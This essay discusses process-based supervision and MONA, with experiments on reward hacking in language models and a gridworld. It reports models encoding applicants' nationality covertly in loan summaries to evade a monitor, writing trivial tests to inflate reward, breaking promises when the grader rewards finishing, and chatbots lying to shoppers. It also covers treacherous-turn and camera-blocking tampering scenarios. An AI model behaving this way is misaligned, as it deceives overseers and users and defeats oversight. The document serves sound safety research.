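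Karnofsky argues that learning to write misleading proposals is much less dangerous than learning to seize resources. An AI rewarded for what happens in the world can gain by interfering with anything that affects the result. If the reward depends on the plan instead, he argues, the AI has only a fairly simple process to manipulate, in which a person reads the plan and registers approval. An AI that becomes good at manipulating this process writes misleading proposals, but it has not been rewarded for quietly acquiring money, accounts or allies. Byrnes accepts this point and agrees that the scheme solves the narrow problem he set for it.

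A recent experiment shows what the lesser failure can look like. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Under the first two rewards they tried, which scored each investigation on its own, Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, which is mildly encouraging for an auditor who compares several proposals. But all these rewards applied to whole investigations, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would mislead someone who checked each step.

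Karnofsky's comparison is most convincing when a single step can't do much harm. If the AI talks the auditor into approving the wrong bolt, the company loses some money. But in Byrnes's version the AI may also propose commands for a script to run on a remote server, and one command can do serious, permanent damage. An auditor who misunderstands such a command will reinforce it. The company therefore has to keep the steps small and score them separately.

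### Wanting what the auditor expects

Byrnes's more serious worry is a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well throughout training and then turns against the people in charge once it is able to. There may be no earlier misbehaviour for the audits to reinforce or discourage, so safety depends on the goals the AI has acquired.

The auditor's scores depend partly on what the auditor expects to happen to the aeroplane, so an AI that predicts them well will form its own expectations about the aeroplane's future. Byrnes thinks it will probably come to want some of the futures it predicts. He concedes that training will discourage the AI whenever it gives up a high score now for something later, but it may rarely have to make that choice. Suppose that in 95 audits out of 100, the proposal that best serves the future the AI wants is also the one the auditor likes best. Those 95 audits strengthen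 the AI's long-term desire, and only the other five weaken it. None of the five need resemble a situation in which the AI could escape human control, and if its first escape attempt succeeds, it will be too late for training to correct the desire.

Byrnes also expects training to be "finders keepers", meaning that if several motives would explain past rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the one it happens to find first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical setting, where a model's final solution can depend on which strategies it tries early.

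The audits reward abilities that would help the AI act on such a desire. The AI makes better use of its five hours of private thinking if it can plan ahead, invent new strategies, recognize what it is confused about and work out in detail how the auditor will react. The AI has never been rewarded for carrying out a long plan in the real world, but Byrnes doesn't expect that to stop it from using the same abilities there. He would stop worrying if the AI could do only a little hidden thinking before each proposal, but he would then doubt that it could do much useful work.

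Karnofsky accepted that goal misgeneralization could still cause trouble. In a reply that Byrnes quotes, he judged that, with process supervision in place, this was noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. He put significant weight on the possibility that efforts to train an AI's internal workings directly will fail, but that goal misgeneralization won't be a real problem anyway. In support, he cited a discussion with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, about a hypothetical AI that learns almost entirely by imitating human writing and only very slightly from reinforcement.

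Byrnes mostly shares Karnofsky's optimism about that hypothetical AI, but his reason is that it imitates humans. He argues that an AI that plans only in typically human ways, for typically human ends, is unlikely to attempt a coup against humanity. He thinks that audits add nothing to this argument and that rewarding long stretches of hidden thinking weakens it. He also doubted that an AI trained with so much imitation and so little reinforcement could be powerful enough to transform the world. AI companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so the hypothetical AI is now a poorer guide to current systems.

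Karnofsky also suggested that misleading stand-ins for the intended goal may do less harm under process supervision than under outcome supervision. Byrnes thought this possible, but said it would only mean that outcome supervision is even worse. Karnofsky's point does little to reassure someone who, like Byrnes, wants a method that is safe by itself, but it is still a good reason for a developer choosing between the two methods to prefer the audits.

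Byrnes would rather intervene directly on an AI's motives than rely on scoring what it does. In a later essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that almost every reward function in the research literature will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. An auditor who sees only the printed proposal, not the thinking behind it, seems to supply this kind of reward.

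### Do models learn to aim at the grader?

Byrnes based his argument on AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does, and warned that the argument might not apply to language models. Researchers have since tested a related question, whether reinforcement learning makes language models try to satisfy whatever is scoring them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who worked with OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

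Reward seeking is hard to measure because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for helping its user, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs to distinguish the two. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain way of writing code and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The extent to which the copies then write code differently, each following its supposed grader's preference, measures how much the model seeks reward. Testing only a belief about the grader would not have been enough, because the model might infer that users share the grader's preference.

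They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the gap between the two changed comparatively little. The increase in following the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

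Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could not finish its programming task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
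|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents did not teach it to cheat. The results showed that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

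The same measurement was also higher for models that had already learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the tests. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b model and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues caution that the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and that they had to adjust their documents considerably before the method worked reliably.

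Other researchers are studying why such tendencies spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant even if they are rare at first.

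*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to study how traits change in training. The formula divides the change in a trait's average level into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait itself. The selection part depends on the covariance between the trait and reward, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to score higher. Suppose a fifth of the AI's aeroplane proposals come from thinking about the aeroplane's distant future, and that these score 0.7 on average while the rest score 0.6. The covariance is positive (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016), so selection makes such thinking more common, whether or not it caused the higher scores.

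The experiment tracked three patterns of activity inside a language model while it trained on school mathematics problems. The direction of each pattern's change matched its initial correlation with reward, although the size and course of the changes varied. This supports part of Byrnes's argument, because the formula applies to an auditor's scores as well as to correct answers. Nobody has yet shown that wanting a particular future spreads this way.

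Results from ordinary reinforcement learning apply only partly to step audits. An audited AI also has a grader, so it too can gain by learning what the grader likes, and a company that audited many kinds of project would provide the varied training that is supposed to favour reward-seeking. But in the promise-breaking test, honesty conflicts with finishing the task. An auditor who saw the AI propose using the tool it had just promised not to use could mark that step down, even if it would have finished the task. The 78-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how an audited model would behave. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with step audits and one on results, and measure reward-seeking in both.

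The period over which a model seeks reward also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes seeking reward over a whole episode from seeking it for a single action. An AI that seeks only to pass its next audit has little reason to spend weeks gathering resources, whereas one that seeks high scores for years might try to take over the scoring. The o3 results don't separate these cases, and they don't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Seeking approval to protect another goal would be much closer to what Byrnes fears. So far, the evidence gives more reason to expect audited models to tailor their proposals to their auditors, which Karnofsky already accepted, than to develop long-term aims.

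### One bolt among a thousand

Byrnes feels more strongly about the loss of ability. He suspects that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous might accomplish nothing significant if each step is audited. In his example, the AI designing the aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel, a heat treatment that affects how the metal performs. This may be an excellent question, prompted by something the AI worked out weeks earlier, but the auditor has not followed the project and does not know that.

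The AI works on the aeroplane only to earn a score, so it will propose whatever scores best. The audits must therefore be able to distinguish the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand, or a million, that look much like it. Confirming that the question is a good one is not enough, because if a thousand proposals would all get the same score, training does not favour the useful one. Byrnes therefore expects the project to go worse than if the auditor ran it alone, until the audits become so thorough that the auditor is repeating much of the work.

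He thinks it is misleading to compare the audited AI to a lazy employee. Even an employee who doesn't care about the company knows they will have to deal with the replies to their emails. The audited AI has a reason to care about a reply only if the auditor might anticipate it.

Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. Byrnes imagines an AI working on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The AI says it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, because a false claim of uncertainty would earn the same score. Training therefore favours purchases that look informative to the auditor over those that would answer the AI's own questions.

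This argument is strongest for an AI that has to learn from audits alone which proposals are useful. A language model has already learned much about engineering practice from human writing, and may ask good questions about bolts because engineers do. The audits would then only need to avoid training this habit out of it. Byrnes allows that auditing each step may not make the AI of 2023 less capable, and may even make it more capable, but he expects a severe loss of capability as systems advance and discover things their auditors don't know.

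According to Byrnes, Karnofsky disagrees with him about how much usefulness an audited AI would lose. Karnofsky's 2022 essay at least partly answers this concern. It lists audited planners among several kinds of deliberately limited AI, which might be less useful than the most capable systems but still good enough to improve computer security or help with safety research. Karnofsky also wanted other AI systems to help people check difficult work, and he wanted AI to teach its overseers. For example, if people asked for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available, he preferred an AI that explains the engineering well enough for them to build the panel themselves over one that gives them instructions and points out that its instructions have worked before. An auditor who had learned that much about aeroplanes might recognize the right question to ask about bolts.

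Teaching of this kind would lower the cost, but it takes time, and some good ideas will remain too hard to explain.

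## The loan-application experiment: approval from forecasts and from replayed outcomes

Byrnes's auditor scores a proposal before anyone carries it out, so later events can't change the score. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the same idea into a training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), and tested it on language models. They released the paper in January 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In their loan-application experiment, a one-step horizon stopped a reward hack that ordinary training had produced. The hack returned when the approval for a step depended on how the task ended, even though the horizon was still one step.

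### A reward for now and a forecast of later

MONA splits the reward for an action into two parts. The immediate reward, r_I, is whatever the task pays for that action by itself. The approval, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In each state s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Ordinary training would replace r_A with the rewards that actually arrive later. In the online shop, the clearance sale has an immediate reward of £500 and the checkout repair has an immediate reward of −£200. An owner who correctly forecasts the following two weeks gives the sale an approval of 200 and the repair an approval of 1,200. Adding reward and approval gives 700 for the sale and 1,000 for the repair, so one-step training favours the repair.

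Unlike ordinary rewards, approval must not depend on direct observation of what the action led to. This restriction excludes step scores that software calculates from final results, a common practice in mathematics training. Farquhar and colleagues otherwise allow many sources of approval, including human ratings, a model that predicts human ratings, a hand-written formula and an AI that checks each step against written principles.

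The agent can still do better than the overseer. Suppose the owner would always hold the sale, but can accurately forecast how well the shop would do under their own management after either action. An AI trained on those forecasts chooses the repair. In general, if approval equals what an expert would earn from the next state onward, the trained policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state. This result assumes accurate forecasts and perfect optimization, and it concerns measured reward, which may not be what the owner wants.

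### What the agent gains by controlling

The main theorem about MONA's safety uses a *causal influence diagram*, which shows the agent's action, the states of the world and the rewards as points, with arrows from each point to whatever it affects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training uses to reinforce the action.

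Under ordinary training, all later rewards count. In the shop, the week 1 request for administrator rights affects the state of the accounts in weeks 2 and 3, and through it the final profit report. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, by the theorem, it has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces and the two rewards for that action, r_I and r_A.

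The theorem depends on the diagram having no arrow from later states to r_A, which the rule against using observed consequences forbids. If the owner waits until week 3 and then scores the request by reported profit, this adds the arrow and completes the chain. The incentive to rig the accounts then returns, even though the horizon is still one step.

Even when the overseer follows the rule, the agent has an incentive to control r_A itself by misleading the overseer. The theorem also describes which behavior training rewards, not what a trained model will do. Farquhar and colleagues could not straightforwardly prove that MONA rules out any class of multi-step hack, because an agent might stumble on one whose first steps look good for other reasons. They think this is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for such hacks.

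### Loan decisions from biased data

The loan task has two steps. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, first reads an application for a $5,000 loan and writes a summary of the factors that matter. It then sees only its own summary and answers "accept" or "reject". It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality.

A second copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with frozen weights, monitors the summaries. It rates each one from 0 (no reference to nationality) to 10 (nationality is explicit and guides the decision), and the agent loses 0.1 points of reward for each point of the rating. The agent has no private scratchpad, so the monitor reads everything it writes in the first step. The agent earns 1 if its final decision matches the label in the data and −1 if it does not.

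Farquhar and colleagues generated the applicants by computer, with random ages, incomes, genders, occupations and qualifications, and with expenses close to income. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Nationality therefore always matches the label, while cash flow matches it 70% of the time.

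An agent that uses only cash flow can earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average. None of the other details help, so a higher average means that nationality has influenced the decisions. An agent that always knows the nationality can earn 1.

The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using five random seeds for each. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the loan decision also reinforced the summary that preceded it. Under ordinary training, the agent's score rose close to perfect because its summaries came to encode the applicant's nationality in a form that the monitor did not catch. The average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002, out of a maximum of 1. MONA's penalties were just as low, but its agents scored about 0.4.

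To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The score of an agent that followed nationality perfectly would fall from 1 to −1, while the score of an agent that used only cash flow would stay the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, and the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

The approval in this comparison was barely a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues count the monitor's rating as foresight approval because it relates only indirectly to the final goal, but they acknowledge that it covers one narrow criterion and offers little other guidance. Since the monitor hardly ever penalized anything, it can't have taught the MONA agents much about writing summaries. They seem to have improved mainly at the second step, by learning to make better decisions from neutral summaries. The experiment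 is therefore good evidence about what happens when the reward for a decision no longer reaches the earlier step, but weaker evidence that an overseer's forecasts can guide an agent through a long task.

Farquhar and colleagues announced MONA in a post, and a reader asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. The reply was that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks. In the loan task, the agent started out as the same model as the overseer, so the trained agent had improved on what the overseer would have done. Part of that improvement came from feedback on whether the loan decision was correct, which no AI overseer supplied.

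### Replaying the decision with a frozen model

Another version of the loan experiment based approval on a *rollout*, which plays a task forward from some point to see how it ends. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The horizon remained one step. Because the frozen model does not learn, the agent also could not develop a shared understanding with its later self about how to read the summaries.

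| Training | What reinforces the summary | Horizon | Do decisions depend on nationality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The monitor's rating and the reward for the agent's own decision | Two steps | Yes |
| MONA with a rating | A language model's rating of the summary | One step | No |
| MONA with a replay | The reward for a frozen model's decision | One step | Yes |

Some invented figures illustrate why the hack came back. Suppose the frozen model matches the label 70% of the time when it reads neutral summaries, so those summaries earn an average approval of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If another way of writing raises the match rate to 85%, the average approval rises to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and one-step training favours the new summaries by 0.3. The agent doesn't need to plan or understand why they do better. Farquhar and colleagues report that agents quickly learned to exploit approval of this kind.

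The loan replay is a small, automatic version of Shah's 2020 suggestion that overseers score actions after watching the whole task, and the result supports Ngo's objection to that suggestion. A member of the MONA team had independently thought of rewarding a strong model's steps by letting a weaker model finish the task. In the discussion of the announcement by Farquhar and colleagues, this researcher said the method had the advantage of grounding the reward in real results, but that the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a hack.

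The replay result also raises a doubt about the main experiment. If the summaries could sway a frozen model, perhaps the original hack needed only one step. Farquhar and colleagues checked this by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen decision-maker at different points in training. They measured what share of the agent's reward was lost when the frozen model made the decision instead. For example, if an agent earned 0.4 and the frozen model earned 0.2 from the same summaries, the loss would be 50%.

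For MONA agents the loss was about 50%, which fits the view that they had learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries. For ordinary agents it started small and rose to a similar level by the end. So early in training, their summaries already influenced a decision-maker that had learned nothing about them. Later the agents found a better hack, in which the second step had learned to use what the first step supplied. MONA with a rating prevented both hacks because the reward for the loan decision did not reinforce either kind of summary.

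### Why a separate query would not help

Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen replay as conceptually related to *decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues used in 2020 to remove most of the remaining tampering by their apple-collecting agents. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, called the *query*. Training reinforces only the query.

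Suppose pushing a block adds 50 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent asks for approval of the action it has just taken, pushing the block earns an extra 50 and training reinforces it. Under decoupled approval, the extra 50 goes to whichever action the agent happened to draw for its query, which may well have been picking an apple. Over many steps, no action gains an advantage from the tampering.

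The proof for policy gradients, a standard training algorithm, is short. Let δ(s, k) be the overseer's true approval of query k in state s, and let c be the distortion that results from the action the agent took. The average training update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)]

where π(k | s) is the probability of drawing k, and ∇log π(k | s) is the change in the weights that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws the action and the query independently, the part of the update that contains c equals E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]. The second factor is always zero, since probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. What remains is the update that honest feedback would have produced.

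Q-learning, the other algorithm Uesato and colleagues tested, needs a further correction because it updates its estimates more often for actions it requests feedback on more often. Without the correction, the agents tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. The researchers also trained a separate network to detect tampering so they could penalize it. The detector recognized tampering well in an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to evade it and tampered in 84% of episodes. Decoupled approval has the advantage of not requiring anyone to recognize tampering.

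The proof requires the distortion to be the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues warn that many realistic kinds of tampering break this condition, and the loan summaries break it too. A summary that includes nationality scores better when replayed because of its content. If the agent drew a second summary and asked about that one, the second summary would also go to the frozen decision-maker and receive the same extra reward.

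The approval in the apple world was also based on outcomes, in a sense, since it came from a network's estimates of future rewards. But that network had learned in the version of the world with secure feedback, so the trick could not raise its estimates. In the loan replay, the trick affects the result that determines the approval. Approval based on outcomes therefore seems less dangerous when the agent's trick cannot influence those outcomes, though an overseer would have to know this in advance.

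### A monitor with its sign reversed

In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent received more reward for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The results hardly changed. Under ordinary training, the agent still avoided mentioning nationality openly, and its summaries still conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and they suspect earlier safety training was the cause. An agent that almost never mentions nationality openly has little chance to learn that doing so would be rewarded.

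The accidentally reversed run shows that the hidden reasoning can be explained without punishment from the monitor. The reward for correct decisions can explain why the agent came to use nationality, and the model's existing reluctance can explain why it did so covertly. Without that run, the model would seem to have learned to hide its reasoning because the monitor punished openness. Farquhar and colleagues still advise developers not to combine monitor-like rewards with a full horizon unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. That may be good advice, but this experiment does not show that the monitor caused the hiding.

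The conclusion about outcome pressure still holds, and is perhaps clearer. The hack appeared whether the monitor punished mentions of nationality or rewarded them, so the pressure must have come from the reward for the final decision. But the form of the hack evidently depended on the starting model's tendencies. In early versions of the test-writing task described below, the model tried to cheat so rarely that ordinary training and MONA both produced safe behaviour.

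Nobody appears to have repeated the loan experiment on newer models. The one later test of MONA, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), uses a simple camera gridworld. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) studies loan approvals but not MONA, and compares two models built on the same base. The model trained by reinforcement learning on answers that software can check favoured female applicants without citing gender as a factor in its reasoning. The model trained on examples slightly favoured applications with a formal tone. Models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash evidently also use factors that are missing from their stated reasoning, but these biases arose without a reward designed to encourage them.

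### Writing tests for one's own code

The second language-model experiment compares the training reward with a separate measure of true performance. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A language model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The code earns a reward for the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Across ten random seeds, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led the agent to repeat one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a set of good tests that the researchers had kept back. MONA agents, trained on the same rewards, earned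 less measured reward but did much better on those tests.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it tried during training. MONA also did not prevent single-step hacks. The agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the length penalty, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this.

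A further experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it could pay. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did explore ways of colluding, and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up. Rewarding a multi-step hack therefore does not guarantee that agents will learn it. The loan and test-writing tasks were also deliberately easy to hack, so that the researchers could observe hacking and compare methods. They show what MONA can prevent, but not how often such hacks would occur in ordinary use.

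### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, and the frozen replay is one of them.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Where outcomes enter |
|---|---|
| 1. Forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | In the overseer's imagination |
| 2. Forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | In the overseer's imagination, without seeing the agent's later actions |
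| 3. Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | In the forecaster's expectations, which the overseer may not understand |
| 4. Finishes the task in an accurate simulator or in reality | In the observed result of the overseer's own actions |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in an accurate simulator | In the observed result of the agent's simulated actions |
| 6. Plays out the whole task in reality and repeats the calculation of ordinary training | In the observed real result, exactly as in ordinary training |

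An overseer who forecasts how they would finish the task themselves will approve only plans they could carry out alone, which severely limits the agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect that forecasting the agent's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they classify the approval in their main experiments as this kind.

Observed outcomes first enter the reward when the overseer finishes the task and scores the agent's earlier action by the result. An honest overseer would not knowingly complete a hack, but may complete one without realizing it. For example, the shop's AI might set up the accounts in week 1 so that the owner's routine bookkeeping in week 3 inflates the reported profit. An owner who scores the week 1 action by that profit reinforces the trick. The frozen loan decision-maker plays the same role as the owner. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator instead, most of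 MONA's protection is gone, although training still won't reward tricks that depend on real-world features the simulator leaves out.

The stronger forecaster is the hardest case to classify. Farquhar and colleagues recommend prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen and the price reflects their combined forecast, as a high-effort source of foresight approval. But they also warn that traders in the loan task might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the price was high. When a reader of the announcement raised a similar concern, the team agreed that with a prediction market, individual people might no longer understand the agent's strategy.

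In April 2025 the researchers took a firmer position, writing that an overseer should not rate outcomes predicted by a highly accurate simulator of the future, such as a prediction market. The loan task shows why. A neutral summary leads to an average reward of about 0.4, while a summary that carries nationality can lead to an average close to 1. A perfect forecaster would predict both figures correctly, so training the agent on its forecasts would have the same effect as training it on the real results. But an overseer who reads both summaries and sees nothing unusual would expect about the same reward from each, so training on those expectations would not favor the summary with the hidden information.

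Banning *observed* consequences is therefore not enough, and the forecast must also rest on reasons the overseer can follow. A market could still be useful in other ways, such as warning that an action might do harm, but a bare price for the expected reward lets outcomes the overseer does not understand influence approval.

The rule may be too strict in another way. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, Shah considered an AI that books a restaurant table through a web browser. He suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. A web page can also mislead an overseer, but an agent can do much less to shape one page than to shape the outcome of a long task.

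Outcome optimization can also return if developers train the overseer on results. Another reader suggested letting a weaker, trusted model make the decisions and rewarding a stronger model for advice the weaker one liked. The reply was that if the weaker model is trained on results, it will learn to accept whatever advice works and stop restraining the stronger one. The reader answered that a small amount of such training might preserve most of the weaker model's original judgement. No experiment has settled how much of this training would be too much.

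### When hindsight is better

Foresight approval has its own serious weakness, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied in chatbots that advise shoppers. Companies commonly train chatbots on ratings people give at the end of a conversation. At that point a shopper has not yet used the product, so the rating reflects what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can influence those expectations by lying.

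In their main task, a shopper wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which of three products has it. The shopper's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the feature. If they buy a suitable product, their utility is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price they paid, so the cheapest gives 1. If none of the three televisions has 8K resolution but the chatbot says one does, a shopper who believes it expects a utility of up to 1 but gets −1. A shopper who hears the truth buys nothing and gets 0. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth straight after the conversation, but a lower one after delivery.

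Liang and colleagues trained open-weight Llama models on immediate ratings and on hindsight ratings, with a larger language model playing the shopper. For the hindsight ratings, the larger model simulated what followed from the shopper's decision before rating the conversation as the shopper. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with help from one of the two kinds of chatbot.

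| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. An overseer who gives foresight approval, like these shoppers right after the conversation, doesn't yet know the outcome, so the result is direct evidence that foresight approval can reward deception.

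Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery and false reassurance are single-step hacks, which MONA does not claim to prevent. They cite their own frozen replay as an example of what can go wrong with hindsight. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep outcomes out of approval and to address single-step deception with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they could not judge well alone. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would first improve monitoring and detection of reward hacking.

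The two results are compatible because the outcomes in the two experiments differ. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, and Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be kept independent of what the chatbot says, so that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to lie. The shopper also wants the outcome that the simulator reports. In the loan task, the agent's summary directly affects the frozen model's decision, and the data reward a use of nationality that the designers reject. Hindsight works well when the final measure is right and the agent cannot influence it. Liang and colleagues expect longer, multi-stage processes to need more elaborate simulations.

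The choice is harder for a developer who doesn't know whether those conditions hold. A shop owner who scores the AI's requests in advance may fall for a persuasive false explanation, while one who waits for the accounts may reward the AI for tampering with them. In their reply, Farquhar and colleagues rely on scalable oversight to make the first mistake rare, but neither their experiments nor those of Liang and colleagues include a task in which an agent could both make a persuasive false claim and carry out a multi-step attack on the final measure.

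## The camera gridworld: lengthening the horizon and weakening the approver

The loan task has only two steps, so the reward for the final decision either reinforces the summary or it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues also built a small simulated world in which a task can last 50 steps. There they could let rewards reinforce actions further back, a few steps at a time, and make the approval less accurate by known amounts.

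### Two boxes and a camera

The world, called Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid based on a 2015 toy model by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around the grid and can push two boxes. There is a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera at the right end of the bottom row points along that row towards the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The episode (one run of the task) ends when the camera sees a box go in.

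The agent earns 1 for every box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers' intended reward, which the agent never receives, gives 1 for the first box and takes away 1 for each further box. While the camera works, the two rewards match because the episode ends after one box. But a box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can push the other box in unseen and then finish by pushing in the blocking box.

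Suppose that from some starting position the agent needs 6 steps to put one box in the hole, and 14 steps to block the camera and put both in. The intended behaviour earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.14 = 1.86. When the agent pushes a box in front of the camera, it receives only the usual 0.01 penalty for a step. The reward for the extra box comes much later, so training reinforces the push only if it takes into account rewards from many steps ahead.

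MONA replaces those later rewards with approval. In this experiment, the researchers calculated the approval rather than getting it from a person or language model. They first found the best policy for the reward the designers want. The approval for each move was the total reward that this well-behaved policy would go on to earn. For example, once a box blocks the camera, the well-behaved policy might need 9 more steps to put a single box in.

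| First move | Reward for the move | Reward if the agent completes the plan | Exact approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the intended plan | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blocking the camera | −0.01 | 1.87 | 0.91 |

Ordinary training adds the second and third columns, which gives 0.94 for the intended plan and 1.86 for the hack. MONA adds the second and fourth, which gives 0.94 and 0.90. The approval contains no rule against blocking cameras, but blocking scores slightly lower because it delays the only box that the well-behaved policy would put in.

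### Letting in M steps of reward

To get something between MONA and ordinary training, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent count its actual rewards for M steps and then add approval for whatever comes after. Leaving out discounting, the agent maximizes

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M + approval for what follows

A horizon of M = 1 gives MONA, and M = 50 gives ordinary training. In the example, a horizon of 10 excludes the reward for the second box, while a horizon of 14 includes it. A discount factor would reduce that reward gradually with distance, but here it counts either fully or not at all.

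Rewards beyond the cut-off can still influence the agent's first move indirectly. The agent's third move is trained on rewards that arrive after the first move's M steps have run out, and the third move affects what the first move earns. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, but they expect it to do less harm than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

The researchers found the agent's policy by *value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the task to calculate the best move in every position, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent finds the hack by chance, as it does when a neural network learns by trial and error. They then recorded, across different starting positions, how often the agent put no box, one box or two boxes in the hole.

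With exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent does what the designers want. As the horizon grows towards 50 steps, the agent uses the hack more often, until it is the main behavior.

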